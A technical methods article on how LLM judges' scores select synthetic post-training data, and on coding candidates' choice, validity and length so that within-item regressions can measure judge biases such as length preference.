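# LLM judges in generated-data pipelines: measuring what their scores reward and how they shape the selected training data

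## How a judge's score decides what a model is trained on

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text from a very large corpus, then post-train it to shape how it responds to requests. Post-training needs examples of good answers, which are slow and expensive for people to write, so developers now often have one language model produce the answers and another grade them. The grading model, usually called an LLM judge or simply a judge, is prompted to score or compare outputs against a stated criterion. The quality that the prompt asks about is the intended criterion. When the grades determine which answers enter a training set, they also determine what the next model learns to imitate, so it matters whether they follow the intended criterion or something merely correlated with it.

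*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to evaluate chatbots' answers to open-ended questions and found that it agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used a judge's scores to choose training data. A Llama 2 70B model wrote four answers to each new prompt, graded them itself from 0 to 5, and was then trained on the best and worst of the four. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard benchmark rose from 9.94% in the first version to 20.44% in the third. Its answers also became more than twice as long, and Yuan, Pang and colleagues acknowledged that length might account for part of the gain.

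### From prompt to training set

In these pipelines, a generator model answers each prompt several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. Each answer is a candidate, a prompt with all its candidates is an item, and all the candidates before any selection form the candidate pool. Mechanical checks remove unusable candidates. The judge scores the rest, a selection rule uses the scores to choose the training set, and the developer trains a model, called the student, on that set.

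Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline small enough to follow from end to end in *Human or Synthetic?*. They counted every token to find out whether spending a fixed budget on human or synthetic preference labels produces a better student model.

In the first stage, an 8-billion-parameter generator takes on a persona drawn at random from a public collection and writes the opening message of a conversation. New prompts then have it alternate between writing the assistant's and the human's turns, for one to three turns. The generator runs twice with different random seeds for the last assistant turn to produce two candidates. A parallel run produced Reddit-style posts with two candidate summaries each. A script then repairs missing speaker tags and removes openings such as "Certainly! Here's a post". Other rules discard texts whose length is extreme compared with a human-written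 data set, and texts that rely on stock phrases. The generator wrote 214,528 helpfulness conversations, of which 105,882 remained after filtering.

In the second stage a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, reads the conversation and ranks the two candidates 32 times, with their order randomised. The majority vote determines which candidate is labelled "chosen" and which "rejected". Dropping tied votes left about 105,000 pairs. The student is first trained to reproduce the chosen answers (supervised fine-tuning), then trained on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO).

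People use synthetic pairs because they are much cheaper, at about one cent each against an estimated $1.30 for a human-labelled pair. On helpfulness, student models got most of their improvement from the first few hundred dollars of synthetic data, while human data became competitive only at a budget of $13,000. The judge accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the synthetic helpfulness data.

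On average, 91.9% of the selecting judge's votes on a helpfulness pair matched the majority for that pair, so its verdicts were stable. Stable verdicts don't necessarily agree with people's, as Banerjee and colleagues note. A judge that always picked the longer candidate would be perfectly stable too. They did compare a judge with two human annotators, but that judge was gpt-oss-20b, a different model that measured the finished students' win rates. The comparison is no evidence about the judge that selected the students' training data.

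### Scoring one answer, comparing two

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the judge as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), which takes n candidates and returns a result R. The judge evaluates a single candidate when n = 1, compares a pair when n = 2, and compares a list when n is larger. The result may be a score for each candidate, a ranking, or a selection of the best.

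Single-answer scoring is the simplest method to run. The judge reads the prompt and one candidate answer and returns a number. In the self-rewarding experiment, the judge gave up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Yuan and colleagues averaged three draws because the scores varied between draws. The wording of the scale strongly affected how often the judge agreed with humans. With this prompt, their baseline model ordered pairs of answers as humans had in 65.1% of cases. With another five-point prompt, which described the points as quality levels to choose among, the same model did so in 26.6% of cases.

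In pairwise comparison, the judge only chooses the better of two candidates. This can reveal differences too small to show on a ten-point scale, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from six for four candidates to 28 for eight. The order of presentation also matters. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Those models are old, and the test was hard because both answers came from the same chatbot and were often nearly equivalent. Still, two remedies remain in use. Either the judge sees both orders and a split verdict counts as a tie, or the order is randomized so that the effect averages out over many votes.

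Single scores avoid the ordering problem, but their scale depends on the judge. Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. A 7 from one judge may not mean the same thing as a 7 from another, so a later section re-scores competing data sets with one fixed judge.

Either form can include a reference answer. In *From SFT to RL* (2026), a paper on training models to find security flaws in code, a teacher model writes eight analyses of each sample, and the judge checks each one against the known facts about the flaw. The team then drops any sample with no correct analysis. A reference answer makes it harder for a judge to reward something other than correctness, but many tasks don't have one.

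### Four uses of a score

The simplest way to use a judge's score is best-of-n selection, where the pipeline samples several candidates and trains the model on the one with the highest score. This rule always selects a candidate, even when all of them are poor.

A threshold avoids that by keeping every candidate above a fixed mark, however many there are. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) built the fine-tuning data for a Japanese model family this way in *LLM-jp-4*. A mechanical check first removed answers in the wrong format, and the judge then removed questions about the model itself. The judge graded each remaining answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, and only answers that scored 5 on all five were kept. Because detail is one of the criteria, some credit for longer answers may be intentional. A strict threshold also changes the mix of tasks.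 From 50,000 prompts in one mathematics collection, 27,040 answers written at the low reasoning setting passed all the filters, while the Daring-Anteater collection yielded 76,207 from 99,532.

Thresholds can be much stricter than that. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) used three evaluators, each grading a different dimension with a pass mark of 7, and kept 1,871 of 54,236 candidates. Of those, 920 were used as examples of undesirable answers, so fewer than one candidate in fifty became an example to imitate.

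Passing one criterion is also weak evidence of passing another. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran the same generated answers through two gates, one for general quality and one for faithfulness to the source passage. Of the answers from a mid-sized generator, 38.6% failed only the quality gate, 6.5% only the faithfulness gate, and 21.6% both.

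Preference pairs use both the top and the bottom of a judge's ranking. *Olmo 3* (2025) took four completions per prompt, had GPT-4.1 judge them, and labeled the best one "chosen" and the worst "rejected". Two of the four came from weaker models so that the contrast would be large. In early experiments, GPT-4.1 gave better results as the judge than the newer GPT-5. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant in which a specially trained judge compares every pair of candidates against a checklist, and the resulting ranking determines the fine-tuning data.

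What DPO does with a pair is worth spelling out. Let r(y) be the logarithm of the student's probability of writing answer y, divided by the probability that the model had at the start of this training step. DPO minimises

−log σ( β · [ r(chosen) − r(rejected) ] ),

where σ is the logistic function and β controls how far the student may move from its starting point. Training therefore makes the chosen answer relatively more likely and the rejected one relatively less so. The judge's score appears nowhere in the formula. By the time training starts, the score has done its work and is gone, and so are the judge's reasons. The student gets two texts and a label, and any regular difference between the chosen and the rejected texts is something it can learn.

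The last use is reinforcement learning, which uses the score throughout training. The student writes answers, each answer receives a reward, and an update makes highly rewarded answers more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others that the student wrote for the same prompt. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used fine-tuned judges to train models on tasks with no checkable answer. The goal for both judges and students was agreement with a stronger "gold-standard" judge. Calling a judge at every step is expensive, so many teams instead use a cheaper reward model trained on the judge's verdicts. One set of scores can support all of these uses. The pipeline in *Better Literary Translation* (2026) takes the top-scoring translation of each passage for fine-tuning and turns every pair with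 unequal scores into a preference pair. Those pairs are then used either for DPO or to train a reward model for GRPO.

### The running example

The following example is invented, and the later sections return to it. Each item is a workplace dilemma with two options. In one of them, an employee learns that a colleague has been leaving early while logging full hours, in order to care for a sick parent. Option A is to tell the manager. Option B is to speak to the colleague first. A candidate must name A or B in a field that a program can parse, and then justify the choice. The judge's instructions are to score only the quality of the justification, from 1 to 10. Suppose the generator writes four candidates:

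| Candidate | Option in the field | Length of justification | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 60 words | 6 |
| 2 | A | 140 words | 8 |
| 3 | B | 70 words | 5 |
| 4 | none ("it depends") | 150 words | 7 |

Three features of a candidate matter here besides the quality of its reasoning. Its semantic choice is the answer, option or stance it commits to, regardless of wording, which here is A or B. A candidate is invalid if it fails a checkable requirement, as candidate 4 does because its field contains neither option. Length is the number of words in the justification. None of the three is the intended criterion, so a good case for B should score as well as an equally good case for A.

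Without a validity check, the four uses would treat this item as follows. Best of n keeps candidate 2. A threshold of 7 keeps candidates 2 and 4, so candidate 4's unusable answer enters the training set. The preference pair ranks candidate 2 over candidate 3, which trains the student to prefer A to B and 140 words to 70, along with any real difference in reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the group's average score is 6.5, so candidate 4 scores above average and the update makes "it depends" more likely.

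Candidate 2 may have received an 8 because it reasons better, because the judge gives extra credit for A or for length, or through some combination of these. The score alone is compatible with all of these explanations. Length is especially hard to interpret because a longer justification may weigh more considerations and so deserve the extra points.

Even a small undeserved bonus in a judge's scores can skew the selected data. Suppose every item has one valid candidate arguing for A and one arguing for B, equally well argued on average. The judge adds half a point to candidates for A, and scores vary independently around their averages in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. Half a point would be hard to notice in a single score, but if the pipeline keeps the higher-scoring candidate for each item, it picks the one for A about 64% of the time. If it instead keeps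 only candidates that score at least two points above B's average, about 75% of those kept argue for A. The stricter rule therefore moves the selected data further from the pool's even split.

Something close to this has happened with length. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ranked four candidates per prompt by a composite of judge scores, the language of the reasoning, and the lengths of the reasoning and the response, and required the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one. Nothing in the composite rewarded following instructions. The benchmark's instructions were to return only the letter of the correct option. The share of answers that were a bare letter was 99% before fine-tuning, 70% after supervised fine-tuning, and 10% after DPO on the selected pairs. On questions about Hong Kong law, the larger model's score fell from 89.29 to 77.38 because 29 of its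 84 responses did not begin with an option letter.

Cheng and colleagues could trace the DPO damage to their selection rule because the rule explicitly favored length. If the same preference had come from the judge's scores, the written procedure would not have shown it. To find it, they would have had to record whether each candidate was chosen, whether it was valid and how long it was, then compare candidates for the same prompt across many prompts.

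## Recording each candidate's choice, validity and length

Comparing the selected candidates with the rejected ones requires a table with one row per candidate. Each row holds the item's identifier, the candidate's full text, the reason generation stopped, a validity code, whether the candidate was selected, and counts of length and formatting. It also holds each judge's raw reply next to the score taken from it. Anyone who later changes a coding rule can recode the old candidates instead of generating new ones.

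Whoever runs the pipeline should fix the coding rules and code the candidates before looking at the scores. Someone who knows that a candidate got a 9 may read an ambiguous answer more generously. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026), a study of what goes wrong when researchers run regressions on labels produced by language models, offers some evidence for this. A person coded whether job ads offered remote work, sometimes with the salary visible and sometimes without. The codes tracked pay about three times as steeply when the salary was visible. Farahat calls this difference only suggestive, but hiding the scores takes almost no effort.

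### Validity

A program can check most aspects of validity without using a model. It tests, in order, whether generation hit the token limit, whether the text is empty, whether it parses, whether it has the required fields, and whether the choice field holds a permitted option. It records the code for the first check that fails. The token limit check comes first because a truncated reply usually fails to parse as well, and would otherwise be coded "malformed" with no record of the truncation.

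Refusals need their own code, and providers flag them under different names. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether judges keep their verdicts when the instruction is reworded, and coded every judge reply as a verdict, a refusal or malformed output. The same scheme works for candidates. Anthropic's interface marks a refusal as "refusal", OpenAI-compatible ones as "content_filter", and Google's as "SAFETY" or "RECITATION". A script that checks for only one provider's flags will report no refusals from the other providers' models. A refusal written in ordinary prose may carry no flag, in which case it will be coded as malformed unless a further check catches it.

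Separate codes help because the failures have different causes. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models to coach dental hygiene students, each on three amounts of training data. They capped replies at 1,536 tokens, three times the median length of a training response. The Granite model never hit the cap, while the Qwen model hit it in 0, 24 and 11 of 200 replies at the three training sizes. Nearly all of those replies had given the feedback and then continued with repeated, unrelated or fabricated text, a problem that a better parser would not have fixed. The recorded length of such a reply is also the cap, so it is a poor measure of how much the model would have written.

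### Choice

The most reliable way to get the choice is to ask for it in a separate field, as in the running example, and have a program read it. The field can still contradict the text, for instance when the field contains A but the text supports B. The student would learn from both, so the row should keep the field's value and flag the conflict.

Reading the choice from the model's probabilities for "A" and "B" always gives an answer, even when the model was about to write something else. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, quoted a multiple-choice question to a model, including the question's own instruction to answer with a letter, and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right. The model was permitted to answer with one of five numbers. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was instead a letter answering the quoted question. The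 permitted numbers together had a median probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, yet rescaling their probabilities to sum to one still produced a forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts predicted a reader's success no better than chance. The remedy is to check the text the model writes, and to treat the choice as suspect when the permitted options hold less than half of the total probability.

When candidates answer in free text, a classifier, usually another language model, has to identify the choice, and someone has to check its labels against hand labels. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives a small example in which a model rated how specific students' study goals were, from 0 to 2. The model rated seven of ten conversations one point higher than the experts did and matched them on the other three. Its stated reasons showed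 that it was also giving credit for measurable and actionable goals, which the prompt hadn't ruled out. Revising the prompt raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.222 to 0.894, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Agreement with the hand labels looks better than it is if the same labels were used to revise the prompt. The guide therefore divides them into three parts, with 10–20% for trying out prompts, 40–60% for choosing among them, and 20–30% for a final check. As an example of scale, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a human annotator reading 1,200 answers, 100 for each pairing of four benchmarks with three models, to check how well a pattern-matching script and a language model read answers. The classifier's probabilities are also worth storing, because *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that keeping them instead of only the top label can make later regressions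 noticeably more precise.

An invalid candidate has no choice to record, because it never gave an answer the pipeline could use, although one that ran out of tokens may have been heading towards A. Each candidate therefore needs to be coded as A, B or invalid. A single column with 1 for A and 0 for everything else would group the invalid candidates with B. In the running example, the two candidates for A average 7 points, the one for B got 5, and the invalid one got 7. The gap is two points when A is compared with B, but only one when A is compared with everything else. If the judge marked invalid answers down, the single column would show an apparent preference for A even if A and B scored equally. Using one column for A and another for invalid, with B as the baseline, avoids this.

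### What a misread choice costs

A regression estimates a loading for each recorded feature, meaning how much the judge's score changes with that feature when the others are held fixed. Errors in reading the choice distort that estimate. Suppose that half the valid candidates chose A, and that the classifier misreads 10% of each kind at random. The group labeled A is then 90% A and 10% B, and the group labeled B is the reverse. Both groups are mixtures, so their average scores lie closer together than those of the true groups. In the form Farahat uses,

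estimated gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap,

where a is the share of the candidates labeled A that really chose B, and b is the share of those labeled B that really chose A. Here both are 0.1, so the estimate is 0.8 of the true value. The half-point bonus for A from the earlier example would show up as 0.4.

The loss is larger when one option is rare. If 90 candidates out of 100 chose A and 10 chose B, the same 10% error labels 18 candidates as B, nine of which chose A. The estimated loading then falls to about 0.49 of its true value. Items in which every candidate made the same choice also lower the estimate. They contain no information about A versus B, but a single misread candidate creates a false contrast. If candidates are equally likely to choose A or B in half the items and are unanimous in the other half, the 10% error reduces the loading estimated from within-item comparisons to about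 0.59 of its true value.

All of this assumes random errors, which can be corrected by dividing by the right factor. Errors that correlate with the score are worse. Farahat had a 7-billion-parameter language model label 35,618 LinkedIn job ads as remote or not. About 95% of the ads it labeled remote were remote, so checking only those ads would not have revealed a problem. But the model missed 55% of the ads that employers had listed as remote. It missed long ads more often than short ones, and long ads were also for better-paid jobs. The estimated pay gap for remote work was therefore 0.086 log points, compared with 0.14 after correction. About two thirds of the bias came from which ads the model missed, and the rest from how many it missed.

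Judge scores are open to much the same danger. A classifier that extracts the choice from a candidate's justification may well misread it more often when the justification is long. If the judge also rewards length, the misread candidates will have unusually high scores, and no single correction factor will fix the estimate. This is the best reason to put the choice in a structured field, which a program can read equally well whether 60 or 600 words follow it.

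Measurement errors can make an effect look larger as well as smaller. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) points out that in a linear regression with one explanatory variable, random errors make the effect look smaller. With several explanatory variables, even random errors can push an estimate away from zero, and they can distort the estimate for a variable that was measured perfectly. In one of the paper's examples, a toxicity classifier with 92% accuracy obscured a direct relationship between a comment's likes, which were simply counted, and whether the comment disclosed the writer's racial or ethnic identity. Here, if candidates that choose A tend to be longer, misreading the choice can make part of the bonus for A look like a bonus for length.

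Hand labels can fix much of this if they cover the right candidates. Farahat samples from both labels, gives two readers a written rule, and hides the outcome from them. For judge scores, that means checking candidates labeled B as carefully as those labeled A, at all lengths. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests labeling 5–10% of the data by hand. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that regressions on uncorrected labels reported an effect where there was none in 30–38% of cases, instead of the intended 5%. One correction method brought the rate back to 5% with as few as 100 human labels. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance between false findings and missed ones, so reading every candidate may be simplest for a small pool.

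### Length and formatting

Length can be measured in tokens or characters. Token counts depend on the tokenizer, so the same tokenizer should be used for every candidate, whichever model wrote it. The count should cover the text the judge saw and leave out any hidden reasoning.

The regression should use the logarithm of the word count. Going from 60 words to 120 changes a justification much more than going from 1,060 to 1,120, and a logarithm to base 2 treats every doubling alike. The loading is then measured in points per doubling. The table should also include the raw count, because an empty candidate has a count of zero, which has no logarithm.

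Headings, list items and bold passages each get their own count. Longer answers tend to have more of all three, and a judge that likes lists would look like one that likes length if the table held only a word count. For the running example, in which no candidate uses any formatting, the coded rows look like this:

| Candidate | Validity code | Chose A | Invalid | Words | Log₂ of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
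| 1 | valid | 1 | 0 | 60 | 5.9 |
| 2 | valid | 1 | 0 | 140 | 7.1 |
| 3 | valid | 0 | 0 | 70 | 6.1 |
| 4 | option not permitted | 0 | 1 | 150 | 7.2 |

One could also try to remove the effect of length by balancing it in the data. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this for the part of JudgeSense where a judge picks the answer that humans preferred. Human annotators preferred the longer answer in about 70% of usable comparisons, so a judge that always picked the longer one would have looked competent. The team therefore kept equal numbers of comparisons won by the longer and by the shorter answer.

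In an early build, they reached that balance by cutting only comparisons that the longer answer had won, using the margin of the human vote to decide which to cut. The two groups then matched on length but differed in annotator agreement, with 16% of comparisons unanimous in one group and 54% in the other. A judge that was just better at close calls would have looked biased about length. The released version also matches the groups on vote margin and number of votes, with 49 unanimous comparisons in each, and always picking the longer answer now scores 50.8%. Keeping the length balance required removing 102 comparisons, which left 130.

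Word overlap caused a similar problem in another part of the benchmark. The team chose wrong passages that shared many words with the query so that overlap wouldn't give the answer away, but then found that picking the passage with *less* overlap worked far better than chance. Anyone who discards data to balance one feature should compare the remaining data on every other feature they recorded. Adjusting for length in the regression makes it possible to keep all the candidates.

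### Missing scores

Judges sometimes return no usable score, and those gaps need codes as well. In the dental-coach study, five judges graded 1,200 replies on seven metrics, which should have given 8,400 scores per judge. Gemma-4-31B-it left 137 blank, 107 of them on correctness and completeness, and the blanks clustered in its longer prompts. That is only 1.6% of its scores, but 10.4% of the replies lacked at least one. Qwen3.8-27B left 54 blank, including 25 on instruction following, and 19 of those 25 were for replies from the Qwen student. Rerunning the missing cases at temperature 0 gave the same blanks. The two commercial judges left none, though DeShong and colleagues ran them through chat interfaces and warn that the rates may not be comparable.

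A missing score also affects selection, because best-of-n can't pick a candidate without one. It therefore has the same effect as the lowest possible score. If long candidates are missing scores most often, the pipeline will select against them, and no regression on the remaining scores will show this. DeShong and colleagues compared judges only on replies that all five had scored, between 378 and 400 of 400 depending on the metric, and said that their results describe only those replies. Excluding the others seems fine when there are so few.

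It would be harder to defend for one judge in JudgeSense, a Claude Sonnet model that declined about a quarter of its calls on a medical collection. Another judge declined none of the same prompts. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report a worst case, in which every refusal counts as a disagreement. With scores from 1 to 10, one can fill in the missing scores with 1, then with 10, and check whether the estimated loadings keep the same signs.

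## Regressing judge scores within each item

With choice, validity and length in separate columns, one regression can estimate all three loadings. For each candidate,

score = item constant + b₁ · (chose B) + b₂ · (invalid) + b₃ · log₂(length) + error.

"Chose B" and "invalid" are each 1 or 0, and a valid candidate for A has 0 in both columns. That makes A the reference. The loading b₁ is the number of points a candidate for B gets over an equally long candidate for A, b₂ is the same comparison for an invalid candidate, and b₃ is the number of points per doubling of length. (The coded table in the previous section took B as the reference. Switching to A reverses the sign of the choice loading and compares invalid candidates with A instead of B.)

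Each item has its own constant, which absorbs whatever its candidates have in common, such as the difficulty of the dilemma, the wording of the prompt, or a tendency of the judge to score that topic high. Nobody needs to estimate these constants. Subtracting each item's mean from every column removes them:

score − item's mean score = b₁ · (chose B − item's share of B) + b₂ · (invalid − item's share invalid) + b₃ · (log₂ length − item's mean log₂ length) + error.

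In the running example, the scores 6, 8, 5 and 7 become −0.5, 1.5, −1.5 and 0.5. Fitting this equation by least squares gives the same three loadings as fitting the original one with a separate constant per item.

Unanimous items can't contribute to b₁ because the subtraction leaves their choice column all zeros, whether every candidate chose A or every candidate chose B. They still help to estimate b₃. If 1,700 of 2,000 items in a pool are unanimous, only 300 provide direct evidence about choice, and anyone reporting b₁ should also report that number.

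Invalid candidates can introduce indirect comparisons between A and B. One item may have two candidates for B and an invalid one, while another has candidates for A and an invalid one. The regression then compares A with B through their differences from the invalid candidates. This only works if the judge treats invalid answers alike on both items, so it's worth refitting b₁ on only the items that contain both A and B.

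### Why pooling the items can reverse the sign

Suppose two items have two candidates each, all valid and all for A:

| Item | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 7 |
| 1 | 200 | 8 |
| 2 | 400 | 4 |
| 2 | 800 | 5 |

Within each item, the candidate that is twice as long scores one point higher, so the within-item slope is +1 per doubling. Fitting one line to all four points, ignoring the items, gives a slope of −1. Perhaps item 2 is a harder dilemma that takes more words to discuss and that the generator handles worse.

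The pooled slope is a weighted average of the slope within items and the slope between item averages. The slope within items is +1 per doubling of length. Between items, the average score falls from 7.5 to 4.5 over two doublings, a slope of −1.5 per doubling. A fifth of the variation in log length is within items and four fifths is between them, so the pooled slope is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1.5) = −1.

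For best-of-n selection and preference pairs, only the slope within items matters, because those rules only compare candidates for the same prompt. A threshold also compares candidates across prompts, so it would keep item 1 and drop item 2 here even if the judge treats the answers to each prompt fairly.

### Reading a fitted model

Now suppose that a fit to a large pool of dilemmas gives b₁ = +0.8, b₂ = −0.5 and b₃ = +0.6. These numbers are invented. The predicted differences from a valid 100-word candidate for A on the same item are then:

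| Candidate | Predicted difference in score |
|---|---|
| Valid, B, 100 words | +0.8 |
| Valid, A, 200 words | +0.6 |
| Valid, B, 50 words | +0.2 |
| Invalid, 200 words | +0.1 |
| Invalid, 100 words | −0.5 |

The coefficient b₂ shows that the judge penalises invalid answers. But an invalid answer still scores 0.1 points higher than a valid choice of A if it is twice as long, because the credit for length is larger than the penalty. A valid candidate for A would have to be about 2.5 times as long as one for B to get the same score.

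A single item is not enough to support this interpretation. Fitting the model to only the four candidates in the running example gives b₁ = −1.4, b₂ = −1.2 and b₃ = +1.6 with no error, because an equation with four unknowns can always match four scores exactly. The estimates become informative only when the same three loadings are fitted to many items.

A loading doesn't by itself show bias, either. The model has no column for the quality of the reasoning, so if candidates for B argue better, b₁ includes that difference. Length is especially likely to be confounded with quality in this way. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), all six judges gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question, yet writers whose answers ran 2.3 times as long did no better overall. The longer answer to a given question apparently scored higher because it also covered more of the rubric.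 If a separate measure of quality exists, such as human ratings or a checklist of required points, it belongs in the regression as another column.

The regression also assumes that each doubling of length changes the score by the same amount and that the features' effects are additive. A judge might instead reward length only up to 300 words, or only in valid answers. Plotting the residuals against length will usually reveal the first problem, and adding a column for length multiplied by validity tests for the second.

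### Standard errors and the number of items

The standard error of a loading depends more on the number of items than on the number of candidates. A judge may favour B by two points in the dilemma about the colleague and favour A by one point in another dilemma. All the candidates for an item share that item's departure from the judge's average preference, so their errors aren't independent even after the item constants are removed.

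Suppose 100 items each have four candidates for A and four for B. The random error in a score has a standard deviation of one point, and the true gap between A and B varies from item to item by the same amount. Ordinary standard errors treat the 800 scores as independent and give about 0.08 for b₁, but the correct figure is about 0.12. Doubling the candidates to 16 per item lowers the ordinary figure to 0.06 and the correct one only to 0.11, so adding candidates makes the estimate look much more precise when it has barely improved.

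Clustering the standard errors by item corrects this. The method adds up each item's contribution to the estimate, then measures how much those totals vary between items, which allows for any pattern of dependence among candidates for the same item. Resampling whole items, with all their candidates, serves much the same purpose. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a study of judges that grade their own model's medical answers, averaged within each question and computed confidence intervals across the 620 questions. All these methods need a fair number of items. With a dozen, even clustered standard errors tend to be too small.

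### Comparing one loading with another

A loading of 0.8 points per switch from A to B and one of 0.6 points per doubling of length are in different units. Standardising puts them on one scale by multiplying each loading by the within-item standard deviation of its feature, then dividing by the within-item standard deviation of the scores. If half the candidates in every item choose B, the standard deviation for choice is 0.5, and before the division a typical difference in choice moves the score by 0.4 points. If log length varies by 0.4 doublings within items, a typical difference in length moves it by 0.24 points.

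Dividing each judge's slope by the spread of its scores helps compare judges that use the scale differently. One judge might use the whole range and add 0.6 points per doubling of length, while another gives nearly everything a 7 or an 8 and adds 0.2. If their within-item standard deviations are 1.5 and 0.5, each adds 0.4 standard deviations per doubling, and they would push selection towards length about equally strongly.

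Standardised loadings depend on the pool, though. If invalid answers were rare in one pool and common in another, the standardised loading for invalidity would differ between them even if the judge deducted half a point from every invalid answer. It seems best to report both the raw loading, which describes the judge, and the standardised loading, which describes the judge's influence on this pool.

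We can say what share of the variance in the judge's scores each feature explains only if the features are unrelated. Suppose a regression on choice alone explains 20% of the within-item variance in scores, a regression on length alone explains 15%, and a regression on both explains 25%. Then 10% is explained only by choice, 5% only by length, and the remaining 10% by either, because candidates for B also tend to be longer. No calculation on the same data can divide that shared 10% between the two features.

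*JudgmentBench* (2026) tried to measure a similar split by experiment. Annotators had compared outputs of different quality, and the better ones were usually longer. The team then generated new outputs that were longer than the excellent ones and had returning annotators judge the pairs again. In one set of comparisons, 15.8 points of the better outputs' original 24.4-point advantage were associated with length, and 8.6 points remained, but the paper cautions that this doesn't separate length bias from substance.

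The variance inflation factor is a standard check for overlap between features. It equals 1 when the other features don't predict a feature at all and 2 when they account for half its variance. At 2, the standard error of the feature's loading is about 1.4 times what it would be without the overlap. Strong overlap makes the loadings imprecise but doesn't bias them, so one feature's loading may come out too high while an overlapping feature's comes out too low.

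### Scores that reach the top of the scale

Judge scores are capped at 10, and a linear regression doesn't account for this cap. If a judge gives all four candidates for an item a 10, the estimated effect of every feature within that item is zero. If this happens in a third of the items and the judge adds 0.6 points per doubling of length in the rest, the estimated length loading is about 0.4. Two judges with the same preference for length can therefore have different loadings just because one scores more generously.

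Adjusting scores for length can also push them off the scale. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) adjusted each response's score to a reference length, the median for its task level, with a floor of zero but no upper limit. A concise response could therefore score above 1, which represents all the available points.

An ordered logistic model avoids both problems. It assumes that each candidate has a position φ on a continuous hidden scale, and that the judge gives one score or another depending on which cutpoints φ lies between. The features shift φ, and

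log-odds(score ≤ k) = cₖ − φ,

where cₖ is the cutpoint between scores k and k + 1. A candidate near the top can keep rising on the hidden scale while its score stays at 10. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommend this model for scores from 1 to 10 and demonstrate it on simulated grades. The cutpoints also don't have to be evenly spaced, so moving from 8 to 9 can take a bigger improvement than moving from 5 to 6. The price is that the loadings are in units of the hidden scale, and one has to simulate scores from the fitted model to find out what they mean in points.

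Subtracting item means doesn't remove the item constants from a logistic model, so the model has to estimate each one from a handful of candidates, and errors in those estimates distort the loadings. With two candidates per item and pass/fail scores, the estimated loadings approach twice their true values, and adding more items doesn't correct this. It's safer to fit the linear model first and then check it against an ordered model with random item effects.

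### Fixed or random item effects

The fixed-effects model above estimates a separate constant for each item. A random-effects model assumes the constants are drawn from a normal distribution and estimates only that distribution's mean and spread. This gives more precise loadings and works better for items with few candidates. A random-effects model can also include features that never vary within an item, such as the topic of the dilemma.

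The catch is that random effects assume the item constants are unrelated to the features. In the example of the four lengths they are closely related, since the item with the longer answers is the one with the lower scores. A random-effects fit removes only part of the difference between items, so some of the misleading between-item slope gets back in. Its weight is multiplied by

w = error variance / (error variance + n × variance of the item constants),

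with n candidates per item. For the four lengths, if the two variances are equal, w is one third and the slope is −0.43, which still has the wrong sign. If the item constants vary four times as much as the errors, w falls to one ninth and the slope becomes +0.23, still well short of the +1 found within each item.

More candidates per item make w smaller, but it is easier to add each item's mean log length as an extra column. The model can then fit the between-item slope separately, and the loading on a candidate's own length returns to the within-item value. The same fix works for choice and invalidity. For judge scores on a modest number of features, plain fixed effects seem the better default, with random effects for ordered models and for loadings that vary.

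Loadings can also be random. With a random slope, the effect of length can vary across items or judges, and the model estimates the average and spread of those effects. Estimating the spread takes a reasonable number of groups. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) fitted random slopes to the relation between prompt length and failure for five models, but treats them only as descriptive because five models are so few and failure rates are bounded.

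### When the judge compares pairs

A judge that picks the better of two candidates gives no score to regress, but the same model works with a small change. For candidates j and k of one item,

log-odds(judge prefers j to k) = b₀ + b₁ · (Bⱼ − Bₖ) + b₂ · (invalidⱼ − invalidₖ) + b₃ · log₂(lengthⱼ / lengthₖ),

where Bⱼ is 1 if candidate j chose B. The item constant cancels, since both candidates share it. If j is always the candidate shown first, b₀ measures the advantage of being first. The loadings are now in log-odds. With b₃ = 0.4, for example, a candidate twice as long as an otherwise equal rival wins about 60% of the time. Errors still need clustering by item, because the six pairs among four candidates reuse the same four texts.

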